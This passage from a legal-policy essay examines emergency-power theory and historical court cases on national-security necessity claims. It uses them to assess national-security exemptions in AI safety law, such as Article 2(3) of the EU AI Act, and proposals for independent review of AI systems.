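The legal philosopher Dyzenhaus distrusts special regimes even when they contain good procedures. He calls a situation with no legal control over the government a black hole. In a grey hole, some controls exist but officials can still do much as they please. Posner and Vermeule borrowed the term "grey hole" from him. Dyzenhaus describes grey holes as "disguised black holes" and considers them more dangerous than black holes because they let a government claim to respect the rule of law.

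His British example would have met several of Rossiter's conditions. After the September 2001 attacks, the British government took power to detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they might be tortured abroad. It formally derogated from its human-rights duties. The detainees could challenge the finding against them before a specialist tribunal, which also reviewed their cases periodically, and the power would expire unless Parliament renewed it. But the government assumed the threat was permanent, so the detainees faced imprisonment without charge for the foreseeable future. The House of Lords later held the scheme discriminatory.

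Dyzenhaus concludes that a legislature's permission is not enough. He criticises the American law professor Cass Sunstein, who wants judges to require clear authorisation from Congress and some kind of hearing, and otherwise to rule as narrowly as possible. Dyzenhaus argues that legislators, ministers and judges all have a duty to protect people from arbitrary decisions, in emergencies as much as at other times. He accepts that judges know too little about security to do this alone, and wants legislatures to design expert tribunals and similar bodies that can test the government's claims. He thinks judges who cannot do their job should say so publicly instead of approving what they have not examined. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) also responded to Ackerman in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, deploring the fashion for "leaving the Constitution behind" in times of danger.

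Dyzenhaus would not accept the national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act just because it was enacted by an open vote. He would also want to know who can examine a ministry's claim that its purpose is exclusively national security. The waivers in the 2024 American framework would worry him too, because each agency's own officer granted them.

In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), Vermeule replied to Dyzenhaus that black and grey holes are built into American administrative law, and that the hope of removing them all is utopian. He may well be right that they cannot all be removed, since no court can examine every secret decision. But this does not show that any particular hole is unavoidable, and a legislature drafting a new AI law can decide how many to create.

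### Kant's publicity test

In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim (the principle behind it) could not be made public. If announcing a maxim would defeat someone's purpose because everyone would then oppose them, he reasoned, the maxim must threaten everyone unjustly. Naudé's *coup d'État* fails this test if the prince's maxim is that he may kill, without a hearing, any subject he suspects.

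The test applies to principles, not to every detail of carrying them out. Police can announce, without naming any suspects, that they tap the telephones of murder suspects with a judge's permission. Likewise, a defence ministry could publish a rule allowing it to postpone a safety test during an attack, and still keep the model's weaknesses secret. The classified annex that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is more doubtful. There could be good reason to keep technical details in it secret, but not to hide a rule about whom an agency may watch.

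Kant warned that a principle can pass the test and still be unjust, because someone powerful enough has no need to hide his intentions. Article 2(3) passes easily because it is a published rule, but that does not make it fair to a traveller whom an untested system wrongly flags.

### The case for narrower AI exemptions

Critics of AI exemptions mostly want security agencies under the same basic rules as everyone else. In late 2023, Patel and Toomey objected in *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* (Just Security) that President Biden's early AI policy essentially exempted the national-security agencies, including much of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. They wanted these agencies to test systems in real conditions, obtain independent evaluations and offer recourse to people harmed. They argued that any modification of these requirements should be narrow,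 public and strictly justified by a specific security need. Their best evidence was that in 2017 Homeland Security's own inspector general criticised five pilot programmes that monitored social media for not measuring whether they worked.

Publishing an agency's tests could teach terrorists how to avoid detection, which is a good reason to keep the results secret but not to skip the tests. Outside evaluators with security clearance could read the results. Patel and Toomey suggested a new oversight body like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress created after 2001 to review counterterrorism programmes. But such a body can be fragile. President Trump removed three of the board's members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

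The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* opposed the national-security exclusion while the Act was still a draft. The group argued that nobody can say in advance that a technology will serve only national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware nominally for national security that police forces allegedly used and abused. It also pointed out that the Act's duties mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure, which a spy agency should want anyway. It proposed judging each exemption by strict necessity and proportionality.

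The group's draft wording did not overcome the governments' argument from the EU treaties. It preserved EU law only for activities already "subject to Union law", and the dispute was about which activities those are. A security service could also object that it cannot argue the necessity of each tool separately. Legislators could respond by approving low-risk systems in classes and individually reviewing only those that can lead to an arrest or a death.

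The usual argument for exceptions in urgent cases is speed. In *Automating Authority* (2025), the civil-liberties group Statewatch objects to these exceptions in the final Act and doubts that any existing AI system could deal with such an emergency. That doubt is the weakest part of its case, since a software defence against a fast automated attack is easy to imagine. Its complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders cannot tell which high-risk systems each police or migration agency uses when the agencies register them in a non-public part of the EU database.

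The Act's urgency procedure is a fair answer to the problem of speed, because it lets police act immediately but leaves the final decision to a separate authority. When there is an imminent threat to life, police may start using a high-risk system before they have permission. They must then request it without undue delay, and if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. Intelligence services acting for national security do not have to follow even this procedure.

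### Rasser's review agency

The most detailed recent proposal concerns the government's power over companies' models. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide. The next month, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) proposed that Congress create an independent agency to conduct a 30-day security review of frontier models before each release.

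In an acute case, the agency would have 72 hours to check the reported danger and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish an unclassified version of its conclusions. The order would lapse if the agency did not produce a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and courts could review the result. The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow flaw in a model's safeguards might require only a patch and monitoring, while a more serious one could justify restricted access. Congress would have to reauthorise the arrangement periodically.

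Rasser argues that an agency could judge a model in three days, even though developers test their own for months, because it would only check one specific claim against results it already held from the review before release. This is plausible for a known model with a reported flaw, but it would not work for a system that a security agency had built in secret and never submitted for review.

Expertise is the harder problem. Rasser would build on the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 staff and has received a total of roughly $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a framework that relies on the same center, warns that a mandatory review is binding only to the extent that the reviewer has the capacity to carry it out. That framework would let developers release a model if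 the center missed its deadline. Rasser would borrow specialists from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories. They would help the new agency review a company's model, but it would be awkward if Congress later asked them to review an NSA system.

### What an exemption would have to contain

Under this view, a legislature would keep security agencies inside the safety law and let them suspend particular duties. The director defending the hospitals could set aside the testing rule for one named system. Somebody outside her agency would have to approve the suspension beforehand, or within days afterward if she had no time to ask. She would have to state in writing what the danger was and why a quicker test would not do.

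Some duties should have no exceptions. Keeping a tamper-proof log is a good candidate, because it takes almost no time in an emergency and every later review depends on it. Keeping nuclear weapons under human control is another.

The exemption would end on a fixed date, and each renewal would need approval from a more senior official or a larger majority, so that the officer who first granted it could not extend it indefinitely. If the reviewer missed a deadline, the ordinary rule would return. Rasser's lapsing orders protect companies from a slow government. In a safety exemption, automatic lapsing would protect the public, but it could also switch off a useful defence because the reviewer was short of staff. The legislature would therefore have to pay for enough reviewers or allow one short extension.

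The reviewer would see everything, including the system itself, and could end the exemption. Opposition legislators with clearance would receive the reasons for it. The public would learn which rule the agency had suspended, for how long and how often, and a statute would limit any delay in announcing this. Ackerman would care most about the legislators' votes, while Dyzenhaus would care more about whether the reviewer had ever refused.

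A legislature can write permanent rules for military systems, with their own tests and inspectors, so none of this requires an army to put its routine software through a civilian approval process. Article 2(3) does not require any member state to write such rules.

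## Whether national courts test claims of necessity

Posner and Vermeule predict that judges will accept what the executive tells them about a danger, at least until the danger has passed. Dyzenhaus thinks judges can do better, and Rasser's proposed agency depends on their doing so. English and American judges have ruled on claims of necessity for four hundred years. They sided with the government in five of the nine best-known cases, and how much proof they required from it varied greatly.

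### The Five Knights and the king's special command

In 1626 Charles I needed money for a war with Spain and demanded loans from his wealthier subjects without Parliament's consent. He dismissed his chief justice, Sir Randolph Crewe, who would not endorse the loans, and imprisoned more than seventy people who refused to pay. Five of them, all knights, sought writs of habeas corpus in November 1627. The keeper of the Fleet prison answered the writ for one of them, Sir Walter Erle, with a warrant from seventeen privy councillors. According to *The Case of the Five Knights, before the Court of King's Bench*, the warrant gave no reason for holding Erle except "His Majesty's special commandment".

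John Bramston, counsel for one of the knights, argued that the writ existed so that judges could examine the cause of an imprisonment. If the king could leave the cause out, he could hold a subject for ever. John Selden, counsel for another, relied on Magna Carta, which allowed imprisonment only by "the law of the land". He said the clause achieved nothing if a bare royal command counted as the law of the land.

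The attorney general, Sir Robert Heath, conceded that the king had rules to govern himself by, but denied that any court could call him to account for breaking them. He argued that judges could deal with a case if the king named an ordinary crime, but that if the king gave no cause, they should assume it was a matter of state that could not yet be disclosed. Heath appealed to the *arcana imperii*, or secrets of state, and advised the knights to petition the king.

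Chief Justice Hyde agreed. He said the precedents were all against the knights, and relied on a resolution by Elizabeth I's judges that a prisoner committed by the queen's command could not have bail. He held that where the king gave no cause, the judges must presume a matter of state, "which we cannot take notice of", so the king strengthened his case by disclosing less. The knights went back to prison, and Charles released them early in 1628 without charging them.

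Charles still needed money, so he had to call Parliament, which responded to the judges with the Petition of Right. In the text printed in University of Chicago Press' *Amendment V*, Parliament complained that subjects had been imprisoned "without any cause shewed" except the king's special command. Charles accepted the petition, but his government kept detaining people without giving a cause. Parliament legislated again in 1641 and 1679 before habeas corpus became a dependable remedy.

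### Ship Money

English kings had long required ports to supply ships in wartime. Charles I extended the demand to inland counties while England was at peace, and in February 1637 he asked his twelve senior judges whether he could do so, explaining that a trial would take too long. All twelve signed an opinion, printed in *Records of Judicial Cases (1627-38)*, that the king could order his subjects to provide ships when the whole kingdom was in danger, and that he was "the sole judge both of the danger" and of how to prevent it.

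John Hampden, a Buckinghamshire landowner, refused to pay twenty shillings, and the same judges heard his case. Sir Robert Berkeley, who sided with the Crown, accepted that the king could not tax his subjects whenever he liked. But he thought it absurd to let the country perish because Parliament had not voted, and compared Hampden's side to the ancient Jews who would not defend themselves on the Sabbath. Sir George Croke answered that no "allegation of necessity or danger" could replace Parliament's consent. He admitted signing the 1637 opinion, because senior colleagues had pressed him to and assured him that it would not bind him in a real case.

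Sir Richard Hutton ruled against the king without contradicting the opinion he had signed. According to History Today's *Ship Money and Mr Justice Hutton*, he insisted that the opinion covered only a clear and imminent danger to the whole realm, whereas the writ against Hampden mentioned pirates. A judge who considers himself unfit to assess a danger can still ask whether the government has alleged the kind of danger the law requires. Modern courts could do the same with an AI exemption limited to, say, an attack already under way.

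The king won by seven votes to five in 1638. Bramston, who had argued for the knights and was now a chief justice, sided with Hampden on a technical point. Copies of the judges' arguments circulated widely and more people refused to pay, though high food prices and a war with Scotland also contributed. In August 1641 Parliament passed the *Act declaring the illegality of Ship-money*, which declared the levy, the opinion and the judgment contrary to law and ordered officials to cancel the court records. The historian Michael Braddick counts seven judges whom Parliament impeached or threatened with impeachment (Braddick). These judges suffered for having helped the government, whereas Posner and Vermeule emphasise a judge's fear of obstructing it in a crisis.

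### Entick v Carrington

In November 1762 Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, signed a warrant against John Entick, who wrote for an opposition weekly. Nathan Carrington and three other royal messengers searched Entick's house for four hours and carried off his papers. Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, recounts in the London Review of Books' *Entick v. Carrington* that Entick waited to sue until printers connected with another opposition paper, the *North Briton*, began to win similar cases.

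The messengers first relied on a statute that protected certain officers from lawsuits. *Records of Judicial Cases (1763-1820)* reports that the judges held the statute covered neither a secretary of state nor his messengers. The remaining defence was the warrant itself, which the government justified by long practice and the needs of the state. *The Property of Every Man is Sacred* quotes the reply of Lord Camden, the chief justice, that the common law "does not understand that kind of reasoning". He said that if the power existed, it would be in the law books, and he could not find it there. The report in *Entick v. Carrington* gives the narrow main holding that a warrant to seize an accused person's papers in a case of seditious libel is illegal. Entick received £300 in damages.

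Hyde had followed precedents that favored the king. Camden expected the government to show legal authority for the search, and he ruled for Entick because he found none.

Later lawyers may have made too much of Camden's language. Lincoln's Inn, which holds a manuscript report of the case, notes a dispute over whether he ever spoke the famous words. Endicott, in *Was Entick v Carrington a landmark?*, reads the decision as conservative, since it left public authorities with some powers that no law spells out. Camden also did not face a hard choice, because the war with France had ended two years earlier and Entick was a critic of ministers, so nobody could seriously claim that the country's survival depended on his papers.

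### Liversidge v Anderson

Robert Liversidge's case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in 1941, when the country's survival was in doubt. The Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, had detained him under Regulation 18B, a wartime rule. The regulation originally let the minister detain people when he was "satisfied" that it was necessary. After members of Parliament objected, the government changed the test to "reasonable cause to believe" that someone had hostile origins or associations. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked Anderson to state his reasons.

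*Liversidge v. Anderson* (House of Lords, 1941) records that every lower court had refused this request. Four of the five law lords refused it too. According to *Amid the clash of arms the laws are not silent* (Green, 2021), Lord Maugham held that nobody could appeal against the minister's decision as long as the minister had acted in good faith. In practice, this restored the test that Parliament had made the government drop. Lord Macmillan justified this reading by the war. He thought that when "the life of the whole nation is at stake", judges could give a regulation a meaning they would be slow to accept in peacetime (Kiefel, 2017).

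Lord Atkin, dissenting, accepted that a judge in wartime need not lean towards liberty, but he thought "reasonable cause" plainly meant a cause a court could examine. He accused his colleagues of being "more executive minded than the executive", and said the only authority he knew for their method was Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he chose.

Liversidge lost, and the House ordered him to pay the minister's costs, though Green doubts that the order was formally made. The Spectator (1941) concluded that the Home Secretary was now the "sole arbiter", and invited Parliament to decide whether the law should be what Atkin thought it was. The regulation had other checks. Detainees could go before an advisory committee, and the minister had to tell Parliament each month how many people he was holding and how often he had rejected the committee's advice. Parliament therefore knew more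 about his use of the power than the judges did. In 1979 Lord Diplock said in the same House that the majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

The case shows a risk in drafting AI exemptions. If a clause lets an agency skip a test when it has "reasonable grounds", judges may ask only whether the official was sincere, even though the wording appears to set an objective standard. Legislators can reduce that risk by stating that the agency must show its grounds to a court.

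### Milligan and Korematsu

The American record begins with *Ex parte Milligan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1866, after the Civil War had ended. Soldiers had arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer accused of plotting with the Confederacy, in October 1864, and a military commission had sentenced him to hang. The Court held that the army could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open. All nine justices agreed that the commission had no authority over him, partly because the 1863 habeas corpus statute required the government to release prisoners whom a grand jury did not indict. Only five thought that Congress could not have authorised the trial.

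Taney had ruled against Lincoln in *Merryman* during the war, and the army had ignored the ruling. By the time of Milligan's case, the war was over and the government obeyed. Milligan went free, then sued the officers responsible and won five dollars in damages.

President Franklin Roosevelt's lawyers did not see *Milligan* as much of an obstacle. In 1942 the Court let a military commission try eight German saboteurs, announcing its decision within a day of hearing argument. Roosevelt's attorney general then assured him that *Milligan* "should not again plague us", according to *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005).

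In 1942 the US army removed everyone of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, and the government interned about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens. Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders. Fred Korematsu, who was born in California, was convicted for staying at home. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. The majority said that judges must examine restrictions on a single race with great suspicion, but accepted the army's judgement that there had been no time to separate loyal people from disloyal ones.

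The government's own files contradicted parts of its case. General John DeWitt, who ordered the removal, had claimed in his official report that people on the coast were signalling to enemy ships. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated and found no evidence of it. A naval intelligence officer had advised that the authorities could judge suspects individually. Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote warning the justices that DeWitt's account was in dispute, but their superiors weakened it after the War Department objected.

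Researchers found these documents in the early 1980s. A federal judge set aside Korematsu's conviction in 1984, and four years later Congress apologised and paid compensation to the surviving internees. In 2018 the Supreme Court called its 1944 decision "gravely wrong the day it was decided". The justices could not have quoted the evidence in 1944 because officials had concealed it, but they could have required the government to prove the danger at a trial, where Korematsu's lawyers could have questioned DeWitt.

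Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting in *Korematsu*, argued that a military order, however unjust, ends with the emergency, but a judgment approving it leaves a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon". Locke would have recognised this reasoning. In *Ex parte Endo*, decided the same day, the Court ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, whose loyalty the government did not dispute. It held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised officials to keep holding loyal citizens, so it did not have to assess the danger of invasion.

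### Youngstown and Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike. He argued that a stoppage would endanger American soldiers. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, less than eight weeks after the seizure.

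The justices did not need to decide whether the army would run out of steel. In 1947, Congress had given the president a different way to delay strikes and had rejected a proposal to let him seize factories. Justice Hugo Black held that the seizure amounted to making law, which only Congress could do.

Jackson agreed with the result and wrote the opinion that later courts have relied on most. Presidential powers, he argued, are "not fixed but fluctuate" with what Congress has done. He sorted cases into three categories:

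- When Congress has authorised an act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and all that Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he can rely only on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the outcome depends on events.
- When he acts against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He can win only if the Constitution gives him the power and leaves Congress none over the matter.

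Truman's seizure fell into the last category. He returned the mills immediately, and the steelworkers struck for more than seven weeks while the United States kept fighting in Korea.

Under Jackson's scheme, a broad exemption in an AI safety law would make it harder for judges to restrain the president. If a statute required every agency to test its systems and the president ordered one to skip the tests, a judge could hold him to the statute without knowing how dangerous the enemy was. If the statute excluded security agencies, the same order would not conflict with it, and the judge would have to find another law that the president had broken.

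### Reynolds and the report nobody read

An American bomber crashed in Georgia in October 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, including three civilian engineers, whose widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the air force's accident report. The air force refused, telling the court that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security and the development of secret equipment.

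The trial judge ordered the government to show the report to him alone. When it refused, he ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed, six to three, and set out the modern state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security.

The head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more a litigant needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim, but no amount of need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that secrets are at stake. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges could not surrender control of evidence to "the caprice of executive officers".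 But he also held that a judge should not insist on reading a document, even privately, if the circumstances already show a reasonable danger, and he accepted the air force's claim without reading the report. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report on the internet. It described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and missing heat shields that air force orders required, but it contained no details of the secret equipment. The families accused the government of deceiving the Court. A federal appeals court rejected the accusation in 2005, reasoning that officials in the early Cold War could honestly have wanted to protect information about how the bomber itself worked.

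The 2005 ruling may be right about the officials' honesty, but that does not justify accepting their claim without reading the report. In 1950, a judge could have spent an hour reading it, removed anything sensitive, and given the widows the pages about heat shields. The same problem would arise if a faulty military AI system injured someone. The test results would be the best evidence of negligence, and the agency that ran the tests could ask the court not to read them.

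### A v Home Secretary

The House of Lords considered detention without trial again in December 2004, when nine foreign terrorism suspects challenged the British scheme that Dyzenhaus criticises. Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention* notes that most of them had been in prison for almost three years. Because the government had derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights, it had to show both that an emergency existed and that the emergency strictly required the detentions.

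Nine law lords sat instead of the usual five. Eight accepted, with varying degrees of doubt, that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, thought that question was largely a political judgement on which ministers deserved considerable latitude. Lord Hoffmann found no emergency, because he thought terrorists could kill people but could not threaten the life of the nation.

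The majority then asked whether the detention was proportionate to the danger. The government accepted that some British citizens posed a similar threat, but it had no power to detain them. It also let foreign suspects leave prison if they went to another country, where they could have continued plotting. If the country could manage dangerous citizens without locking them up, it was hard to see why it had to lock up foreigners. By eight votes to one, the House held the scheme disproportionate and discriminatory.

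The judges did this by comparing how the government treated two groups of people who posed the same danger. The inconsistency was visible from the statute, so they didn't have to second-guess the intelligence. A court could make a similar comparison in a case about AI. If an agency tests its logistics software before every release but says there is no time to test the software that picks out suspects, the agency ought to explain the difference.

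Under the Human Rights Act 1998 the House of Lords could declare the statute incompatible with the Convention but could not strike it down, so the detainees stayed in prison. In March 2005 Parliament let the detention power lapse and replaced it with control orders, which allowed the Home Secretary to impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on whom a suspect could meet. Most of the detainees left prison, but the orders applied to British citizens as well as foreigners, so Parliament removed the discrimination partly by extending restrictions to more people.

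### A statistical test

Lawyers choose famous cases for their drama, so these decisions may not represent what courts usually do. Epstein and colleagues therefore examined all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the US Supreme Court decided on the merits in its 1941 to 2001 terms. They recorded whether the person claiming a right won, whether the justices heard the case during a war, and whether the case arose from that war. According to *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, a summary of the study, about 23 per cent of the decisions came in wartime.

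The researchers wanted to know how the same case would have come out with and without a war. If Y is 1 when the person claiming a right wins and 0 when they lose, the average effect of war is E[Y(war)] − E[Y(peace)]. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one case, and comparing all wartime cases with all peacetime ones would mislead, because most wars in the period coincided with liberal courts. So the researchers matched each wartime case with a similar peacetime one, taking account of the political leaning of the middle justice, the lower court's ruling, the date, and whether *The New York Times* reported the decision on its front page.

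In wartime, a claimant's chance of winning a case unrelated to the war fell by about ten percentage points. It fell by about thirteen points in free-speech and similar cases and about eight in criminal procedure cases, but did not clearly change in due process cases. The effect was consistent during the Second World War and slight during Vietnam, and the justices returned to their usual pattern afterwards.

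In cases arising from a war, by contrast, Epstein and colleagues found no detectable difference between rulings made during the war and after it. They suggest that the justices in these cases ask whether Congress authorised what the executive did, as in *Endo* and *Youngstown*, rather than weighing security against liberty. They acknowledge that they developed this explanation from the same data, so the data cannot independently confirm it.

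The finding of no effect in cases arising from a war is much less certain than the finding of a ten-point effect in ordinary cases. Only 134 cases arose from a war, and the main matched comparison used 62 of them. The estimated effect was minus one point with a standard error of twelve, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 25 points against claimants to 23 in their favour. The researchers argue that they would have found a large effect if there had been one, but they might well have missed one of ten points.

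Comparing wartime with peacetime also cannot show how deferential the justices are overall. If they accepted the government's account of every war-related case, during the war and afterwards, the measured effect of war would be zero.

Studies of other samples have reached somewhat different results. Howell and Ahmed (2014) studied 75 years of Supreme Court cases involving the federal government and found that, in disputes over statutes that most directly concerned the president, the justices were 15 points more likely to side with the government in wartime. Epstein and colleagues had found no general increase in support for the government as a party, but the 15-point figure covers only that subset of disputes. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative on civil liberties and criminal appeals after September 2001, but only for two terms.

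Deference also depends on the individual judge. Robinson's *Executive Branch Socialization and Deference on the U.S. Supreme Court* examined executive-power cases from 1942 to 2007 and found that justices who had worked in the executive branch supported it more often, especially if they had served there longer. This finding fits poorly with the theory that judges defer because they all lack things such as expertise and secret information, since former officials probably understand security work better than their colleagues do.

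### Timing, statutes and remedies

Courts often act late, as Posner and Vermeule say, but they can also rule against the government while the ruling still matters. *Milligan* came after the Civil War, and Korematsu waited forty years for a court to clear his name. However, the Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* in less than two months, and *Endo* while the United States was still fighting Japan.

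The legislature's actions explain these results better than the dates of the cases do. The executive lost when Congress had refused it the power, as in *Youngstown*, or when nobody could point to a law that granted it, as in *Entick* and *Endo*. It won in *Korematsu*, where Congress had backed the army's orders with criminal penalties. *Liversidge* is a partial exception, because Parliament had authorised detention but the majority stretched the wording. The law lords who ruled for the detainees in 2004 did so despite a statute that authorised detention, and they needed another statute, the Human Rights Act, to apply the European Convention on Human Rights.

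Ship Money fits this pattern badly, since Croke could cite several statutes against the king. But a statute helps little if the official it restrains can remove the judge, and Charles could dismiss his judges, as Crewe had discovered. English judges gained secure tenure only in the eighteenth century.

The claimants received unequal remedies. The steel companies recovered their mills within hours. Milligan received five dollars for eighteen months in prison, and the detainees of 2004 were released from their cells but placed under curfew. Companies also have an advantage before a case reaches a judge, because they know what the government has done to them and can afford to sue. Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon in 2026 for excluding it from defence work, but a traveller wrongly flagged by a secret AI system may never learn that they have grounds to sue.

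### What would show that deference is inevitable

*Youngstown* shows that courts can restrain an executive that pleads danger. Judges may still defer nearly always when the danger is serious and the evidence is secret, however the legislature writes the law. The cases above do not settle whether they do, because so few of them combine a clear statute, a serious danger and a judge who has seen the secret evidence.

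Researchers could compare similar security claims under statutes that require judges to read the evidence and statutes that let them decide whether to read it. If judges who had to read it, with help from independent experts, still accepted nearly every claim, Posner and Vermeule's argument would be much stronger. Lower courts would suit this research because they hear far more cases than the Supreme Court. Many also assign judges at random, which would help researchers separate the effect of the judge from the strength of the claim.

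The government might usually be telling the truth, so a high acceptance rate would not by itself show that courts fail to test security claims. Finding out would require declassifying the files behind a random sample of old claims and checking how many were accurate. The files in *Korematsu* and *Reynolds* embarrassed the government, but they came to light because researchers and a victim's daughter went looking for them, so they cannot show how often such claims are false. Deference would look like reasonable trust if most claims in a random sample proved sound, but if many proved unfounded and judges had accepted them as readily as the sound ones, that would show the judges were not testing the claims.

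## Who defines national security in European and trade law

The judges in the Ship Money case let Charles I decide alone whether his kingdom was in danger. A modern government gains almost as much power if it alone may decide which of its activities count as national security, because the ordinary rule then does not apply to them and a judge has nothing to review. The EU's highest court and the World Trade Organization's panels have both denied governments that power, though the trade panels left them much more discretion. The United States has ignored the panel rulings against it.

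### Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The treaty does not define national security or specify who should. Several governments have read the sentence to mean that EU law does not apply whenever a minister acts for security. The Court of Justice rejected this reading in two judgments on 6 October 2020.

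Both judgments concerned traffic and location data, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. In *Privacy International*, a British campaign group challenged a system under which telephone and internet companies passed these records in bulk to the intelligence agencies. In *La Quadrature du Net*, French and Belgian groups challenged laws that made companies store everyone's records in case the authorities needed them later. An EU directive requires companies to keep such data confidential. The governments replied that the directive could not affect laws they had passed for national security.

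The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that the directive applies when a law makes a company store or forward its customers' data, because such a law regulates what companies do with that data. A duty imposed on a private firm does not fall outside EU law merely because its purpose is security. If an intelligence service intercepts the data itself, without requiring anything of a company, the directive does not apply, and the limits come mainly from national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

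The judges ruled out the bulk forwarding of records to intelligence agencies. They also ruled out routine storage of everyone's records, but a state may order such storage when it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, though the government may extend it if the threat persists. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the government has kept to the conditions. In the same circumstances a state may require automated analysis of all users' data, which is the closest the judgments come to AI.

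The Court also defined national security itself, as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. The general risk of serious crime or disorder falls under public security, which justifies only less intrusive measures. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, who wrote the Verfassungsblog article on the AI Act's exclusion, points out that the difference depends largely on how severe and how near a threat is. A company building an AI system can hardly know which kind of threat its customer will face two years later.

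In France, the conditions were fairly easy to meet. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, accepted that the country faced a threat of the required kind. It allowed general storage for national security and told the government to reassess the threat periodically. The prime minister ordered a year's storage that October and renewed the order a year later. In *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, Rojszczak (2021) criticises how the Conseil d'État applied the judgments and asks whether storing everyone's data violates the essence of the right to privacy. If it does, no safeguard can justify it, and a court need not weigh it against the threat. The Court of Justice did not go that far, so a government can keep renewing a storage order indefinitely if the threat persists.

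### Helicopters, a turntable and Article 346

The wording of EU law gives governments more discretion when they buy or sell weapons. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a state may take the measures "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. It may also withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm those interests. Both provisions appear self-judging, but the Court of Justice has read them narrowly and expects a government to show that it needs the exception.

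For decades, Italy bought helicopters for its fire brigade, coastguard, police and other services from the Italian manufacturer Agusta without inviting competing bids. In 2008 the Court ruled that Italy could not rely on the arms exception, because the helicopters were clearly for civilian use and only possibly for military use. The Court also rejected Italy's confidentiality argument, because Italy had not explained why a competitive tender could not protect its secrets.

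Four years later the judges considered a turntable that the Finnish armed forces wanted for electronic-warfare tests. They held that a product with civilian uses counts as military only if it was specially designed, or substantially modified, for military purposes, and that a buyer's intention to use it in an army is not enough.

Under that test, an ordinary language model would not become war material just because a defence ministry bought a licence. The AI Act's exclusion also covers unmodified commercial products. The EU legislature therefore gave defence ministries more freedom from AI safety rules than Article 346 gives them from public purchasing rules.

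Secrecy need not prevent review either. If the Commission or another member state thinks a government is misusing Article 346, it can take the government straight to the Court of Justice, which rules in private.

### Does the AI Act's exclusion fit the case law?

Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's national-security exclusion probably conflicts with the case law of the EU Court of Justice. She reads the Court's 2020 judgments as limiting the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, with EU law applying again once a private firm is involved. But the AI Act's exclusion also covers private companies. She regards the Court's case law as part of EU primary law, which prevails over an ordinary regulation like the AI Act. She also sees the exclusion's wording as a deliberate response to the Court. Member states first sought almost the same clause in 2021, in negotiations over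 a new electronic-privacy regulation that never became law.

One reply is that a legislature may regulate less than the treaties allow. In 2020 the Court held that Article 4(2) does not prevent the EU from regulating firms that work for security agencies, but it did not require the EU to regulate them. The Court was interpreting a directive that applies to telecoms companies and includes a clause on when states may restrict privacy for national security. That clause would have been pointless if the directive had not covered security laws at all. The AI Act has no equivalent clause, and it explicitly excludes private suppliers.

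This reply seems the better argument on whether the exclusion is valid. Case law interpreting the treaties or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the legislature, but legislators can change a rule that came from a directive. The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, so it cannot by itself bring an excluded system back under the AI Act.

Vogiatzoglou has better support for her claim that the Court interprets security exceptions strictly. The judges could leave the exclusion in place and still stop a ministry from applying it too broadly. They could use their own definition of national security, require the ministry to prove that a purpose is exclusively national security, and reject the claim for, say, routine border control.

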